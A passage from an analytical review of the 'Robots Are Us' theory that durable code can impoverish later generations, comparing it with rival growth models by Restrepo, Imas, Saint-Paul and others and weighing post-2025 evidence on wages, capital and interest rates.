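Emanuel Gasteiger and Klaus Prettner came closer to "Robots Are Us" in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (2022). Their model is an overlapping generations economy with a production function like Korinek and Stiglitz's, in which robots can replace people one for one. Investors buy robots and traditional capital until both earn the same return. This fixes the ratio of traditional capital to total labour, human and robotic, which in turn fixes the wage. Since the young save only out of wages, each generation saves the same amount per worker as the last, and growth stops. With a dynastic household, the same technology could produce endless growth.

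Gasteiger and Prettner's model supports the mechanism in "Robots Are Us", because low wages again limit investment, but the economy stagnates rather than declines. Benzell and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Joseph Zeira, from 2004, in which an economy of overlapping generations also fails to keep growing unless people leave bequests. Gasteiger and Prettner find that a robot tax can raise incomes and welfare, although growth does not resume. The tax moves investment towards traditional capital, which raises wages and therefore saving. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning had found in 2018 that the best tax on new technology was probably small. Benzell and colleagues answer that their setting is different, because future generations cannot bargain with the present one.

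Henrique Basso and Juan Jimeno, in *From Secular Stagnation to Robocalypse?* (2021), modelled how ageing populations affect automation and innovation. In their model, people work and then retire, and resources used to automate existing work are not available for inventing new products. When there are fewer young workers, firms automate more and innovation declines. Growth in income per person slows and the labour share falls. The labour share also falls in "Robots Are Us", but in Basso and Jimeno's model income still grows, and the slowdown is caused by a shortage of workers rather than the shortage of savings described by Benzell and colleagues.

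Dilip Mookherjee, whom Benzell and colleagues thank for comments on their paper, studied the labour share with Debraj Ray in *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2022). They argue that people can accumulate machines without limit but can each supply only one person's labour. As capital accumulates, labour therefore becomes expensive relative to machines, and firms automate to avoid the cost. If every sector can be automated and robots can help to make more robots, growth continues and the labour share keeps falling. Yet real wages can rise indefinitely, because total income grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks. A falling labour share, one of the main predictions of "Robots Are Us", is therefore also consistent with workers growing steadily richer.

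## The argument and the evidence since 2025

By the autumn of 2025 "Robots Are Us" was ten years old and still a working paper. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff wrote that one journal after another had rejected the paper as "too conjectural", and that he hoped to see it published soon. A Bluesky post by Kotlikoff (2025) shows that the essay was out by 4 October. In March 2026 the RePEc entry for Benzell and colleagues still listed only working-paper versions.

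### Kotlikoff against the task model

Kotlikoff thinks economists prefer the task model because it is mathematically elegant and has a happy ending. He objects to its assumption that only people can invent new tasks, since AI now invents things too and few people have ever been able to. He also objects to its dynastic households, which would automatically share the gains from automation with the descendants who lose from it.

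Kotlikoff's evidence that AI can invent is an answer from ChatGPT about drug discovery. The source is weak, though the claim is true. But the claim does not by itself refute the task model, in which wages hold up because people can do the new tasks better than machines, regardless of who thought of them. A drug that an AI system discovers may still need nurses to administer it. Kotlikoff must also assume that machines can do the new work as soon as it exists.

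Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, grants him that assumption. The chapter, written for a National Bureau volume on transformative AI, supposes that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), so that computers can do every kind of valuable work. It also supposes that computing resources, or compute, grow without limit. Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AGI. In the long run, a person whose work machines can also do earns

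wage = A × compute needed to do the person's work

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. Suppose A is 2 and there are ten workers, each of whom would take 5 units of compute to replace. Each earns 10. If computers supply 50 units, total output is 2 × (50 + 50), or 200, and the workers receive half of it. If compute then grows to 950 units, output rises to 2,000. Each worker still earns 10, but the labour share has dropped to 5 percent. Some work, perhaps in hospitality or crafts, may stay with people because automating it is not worth the compute, but it pays less than the compute would cost.

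To show that total wages cannot end up below their old level, Restrepo imagines a small group of workers who withdraw to a zone without AGI and work as people did before. They would produce what they used to earn, and the rest of the economy would lose what they earn now. In a competitive economy no such move can raise total output, so these workers must earn at least as much now as they did before. Pay in particular occupations can still fall, and it can drop suddenly if the software improves in jumps.

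This argument doesn't depend on whether parents care about their children, so Kotlikoff's complaint about dynastic households does not apply to it. But the argument leaves out a problem raised in "Robots Are Us", which Restrepo does not cite. The workers in his zone need only their own skills, and compute grows whether or not anyone saves. In "Robots Are Us", coders need physical capital. Once that capital has shrunk by 65 percent, a group that went back to the old methods would have to pay more than twice the old interest rate for its equipment and could not earn its old wage.

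Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production requires other finite inputs. He replies that the combined income from wages and those inputs would still rise, and that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. That reply applies to inputs that people already own, but not to a stock of machines that each generation has to buy again out of its wages.

### Other ways for an economy to shrink

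Kotlikoff asks in his subtitle what happens when no one can afford to buy what robots produce. His question mixes up two problems, a collapse of demand and the loss of capital in "Robots Are Us". Alex Imas, a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago, has since separated and compared them in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay that probably dates from January 2026.

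In a collapse of demand, the economy can produce plenty but firms cannot sell it. Imas uses a Keynesian model, in which spending determines output:

output = baseline consumption / (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

In Imas's example, baseline consumption is what people buy whatever their income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60 percent of income, average spending from each extra dollar is 62 cents, and baseline consumption of 38 gives an output of 100. Imas then supposes that AI cuts workers' share of income to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Baseline consumption rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Average spending from each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents, output falls to about 52, and machines stand idle.

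Imas's example offers less reassurance than he suggests that such a collapse would require a large fall in the labour share. With baseline consumption at 40, output drops below 100 once the labour share falls below 57 percent. If cheaper goods doubled baseline consumption, the labour share would have to fall below 6 percent for this to happen. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people find new things to want, and Imas points out that they always have, from air conditioning to video games.

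The collapse also requires that the owners' savings do not turn into investment. Normally interest rates would fall until firms borrowed the money, so Imas has to assume that rates hit a floor and that neither the central bank nor the government responds.

"Robots Are Us" describes the opposite problem, a shortage of savings that drives up interest rates. Benzell and Fradkin discussed both scenarios with Imas in the podcast episode *Alex Imas*, and Benzell said he would bet on a shortage of savings rather than a glut.

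Imas thinks neither is likely to make an economy shrink, though either could slow its growth. He notes that one period in "Robots Are Us" lasts 30 to 40 years, long enough for pension funds and governments to respond to a shortage of capital. Households in the model save a fixed share of their resources whatever they expect, so they would not respond even if they foresaw the shortage. His objection is therefore to that assumption and to the absence of a government in the model.

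On the podcast, Imas called the result "Goldilocks", meaning that it disappears if people save a little more or a little less. He is right only about saving more. Saving less makes the outcome worse, and in the main simulation any saving propensity below about one half leaves later generations poorer. Benzell made a more damaging concession when he called his own result "unstable". He said a large enough group of patient savers, such as a university endowment or the Catholic Church, would profit from the high interest rates and rebuild the capital stock. Sasaki had raised the same difficulty in 2021, using a model economy of workers and dynasties.

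Imas recommends addressing both problems with a sovereign wealth fund that pays dividends to every citizen and whose shares nobody can sell. Benzell warned that the timing of the payments matters, because in his model the young would save part of any money they received, while the old would spend all of it.

Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, describes a decline that also hurts many owners of capital. Besides AI replacing skilled workers, this result requires that people buy a different mix of products as they grow richer and that unit costs fall as production increases. Mass production then depends on a large middle class to buy the goods. If AI shrinks that class, firms lose the market that made mass production profitable, and their owners lose along with the workers. In the slides for an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence,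 The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchy* (2024), Saint-Paul contrasts this with a more hopeful view, in which people who lose wages gain from higher returns on their savings over their lives.

### Coders and young workers

In the October 2018 version, Benzell and colleagues called technology booms followed by busts a firm prediction of the model. In the main simulation, real pay rises by 7.6 percent before a long decline. They gave no data on actual coders' pay over time, only that computer and mathematical occupations received 5.25 percent of American wages in 2016.

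Kotlikoff believes the bust has begun, citing a Washington Post report that employment of computer programmers is at a 45-year low. But American job statistics count programmers separately from software developers, who are much more numerous, so part of the decline may reflect a change in job titles. Fewer coding jobs would fit the model, in which more than half of the coders eventually move into services. However, the harm in the model comes from lower pay for everyone, which a count of programmers does not measure.

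A broader study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, looks at all jobs that AI might affect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a revised version in August 2026, based on more data. The study finds no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19 percent below that of their peers, a wider gap than before.

The gap would be weak support for "Robots Are Us" even if AI caused all of it. In the model, everyone working at a given time belongs to the same generation, so it cannot explain why beginners would do worse than experienced colleagues. The people who lose in the model are those born later, regardless of their age. A simpler explanation for the gap is that AI does the work employers used to give to beginners.

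### The labour share and the value of software

The evidence Benzell and colleagues presented in 2018 was strongest for the labour share. On all three of their measures, the US labour share was lower in 2015 than in the mid-1970s. Between 1975 and 2014 it fell by 4.9 to 6 percentage points, depending on how one divides self-employment income between labour and capital. In the main simulation, the labour share rises by 0.7 percentage points before its long fall.

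The labour share has fallen, as "Robots Are Us" predicts, but Benzell and colleagues cite rival explanations. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman attribute the decline to the accumulation of capital, which is nearly the reverse of the paper's explanation. Matthew Rognlie attributes it to scarce land and rising property values. In Restrepo's AGI economy, the labour share also vanishes, but total wages do not fall. A further decline since 2015 would therefore not show whether workers are on course to become poorer.

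The evidence on software depends on what one counts. Benzell and colleagues reported that software's share of American fixed assets had grown from almost nothing in 1960 to just over 1.5 percent, and that the combined share of software and research had risen by about 3.5 percentage points. In the long run of their main simulation, old code absorbs more than a third of all savings, far more than official figures showed.

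Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs argued that the official figures miss much of the code and know-how inside companies. A broader measure of intangible assets subtracts companies' tangible assets from their stock-market value. By that method, intangible assets rose from 17 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 1975 to 84 percent in 2015. In November 2025 Kotlikoff said the ten leading AI companies made up a third of the index's value.

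However, share prices reflect any profit that investors expect, including profit from brands or a lack of competitors. Benzell and colleagues reported a calculation by Simcha Barkai that shows the difficulty. For intangible assets to explain the gap between what American capital produces and what it costs, they would have had to be worth $42 trillion in 2014, or 54 percent of the country's wealth, which Barkai thought implausible.

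### Capital and interest rates

In "Robots Are Us", a shortage of physical capital makes people poorer, so the data on capital matter most. Benzell and colleagues wrote in 2018 that American capital per worker had grown by an average of 2.5 percent a year since 1985, but had been shrinking by 0.5 percent a year since 2011. They added that the official measure understates the decline because it counts intellectual property and better quality as capital, while their model would count some of both as code.

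A more ordinary explanation for the decline after 2011 is that hours of work were recovering from the recession of 2008 and 2009. The series measures capital per hour of work, which tends to rise when firms lay people off and fall when they hire them back. Benzell and colleagues left open whether the trend would last.

AI has since led to heavy investment in data centres and chips, which are physical capital. Kotlikoff cites more than 1.6 trillion dollars of investment in AI over a decade. Restrepo uses estimates that the world's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and the early 2020s. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, agrees that AI investment rose noticeably in the first half of 2025 but thinks people exaggerate it. Companies announce spending planned over several years, such as Meta's 600 billion dollars, and some of the spending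 replaces other investment in information technology.

Even at Bivens's more modest estimate, the investment is hard to reconcile with the main simulation, where capital starts to fall at once because people put their savings into old code. Kotlikoff's essay describes a boom in capital before the bust, but that happens only in other versions of the model. In one of these, the 2018 version with a saving propensity of 0.85, capital first rises by 8.7 percent and eventually falls by 35.8 percent. National income still ends 16.8 percent higher, and later generations are better off. An investment boom therefore does not rule out a later loss of capital, but it resembles this benign case more than the harmful one.

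Interest rates moved in the opposite direction from the model's prediction, as Benzell and colleagues admitted. Benzell and Brynjolfsson proposed a scarce input as an explanation, the "genius" in the title of their working paper, *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*, which Benzell (2019) dates to February 2019. If production also needs a rare human talent, adding code and machines makes that talent the bottleneck. Each additional machine adds less output, so the return on capital falls, and the income goes to the few people who have the talent.

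Adding such talent to "Robots Are Us" removes the sign of a capital shortage. It may also change who loses. By Caselli and Manning's argument, average wages rise if the interest rate does not, provided investment goods do not become more expensive. The average includes the scarce geniuses, so ordinary workers could still become poorer, but the result would be greater inequality rather than an economy in which everyone loses.

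Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, when central banks were fighting inflation, so that rise is poor evidence about the effects of software. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek describes two opposite effects of AI on the natural rate of interest, the rate that keeps saving and investment in balance. Investment in AI pushes it up, while workers who fear for their jobs save more and push it down. Even a rise caused by AI investment would not confirm "Robots Are Us". In the paper's main simulation, the interest rate more than doubles because capital has become scarce, whereas in an investment boom the rate and the capital stock can rise together.

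### The length of the test

All these comparisons cover a short part of the roughly two centuries that the main simulation spans. It is also unclear when those two centuries began. Benzell and colleagues give the silicon chip as an example of an invention that makes code last longer, and Kotlikoff adds the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. If the chip was the decisive change, the bust could already be under way, but if it was the transformer, the first period has barely begun and coders should be enjoying a boom. Either rising or falling pay would therefore fit the theory.

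"Immiserating" also means leaving people worse off than they would have been without the invention. The simulations leave out population growth and other kinds of progress, though Benzell and colleagues note that the model can accommodate them. In a real economy, capital per worker could keep rising and still be lower than it would have been if code had never become durable. Falling capital would be striking, but rising capital does not refute the theory without an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

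A falling labour share, a bust for coders and a growing stock of software all fit theories in which people end up richer. "Robots Are Us" differs from those theories in predicting less physical capital and lower lifetime welfare for later generations. Economists can measure physical capital now, at least roughly, but they can't measure the lifetime welfare of people now starting work until those people are old.
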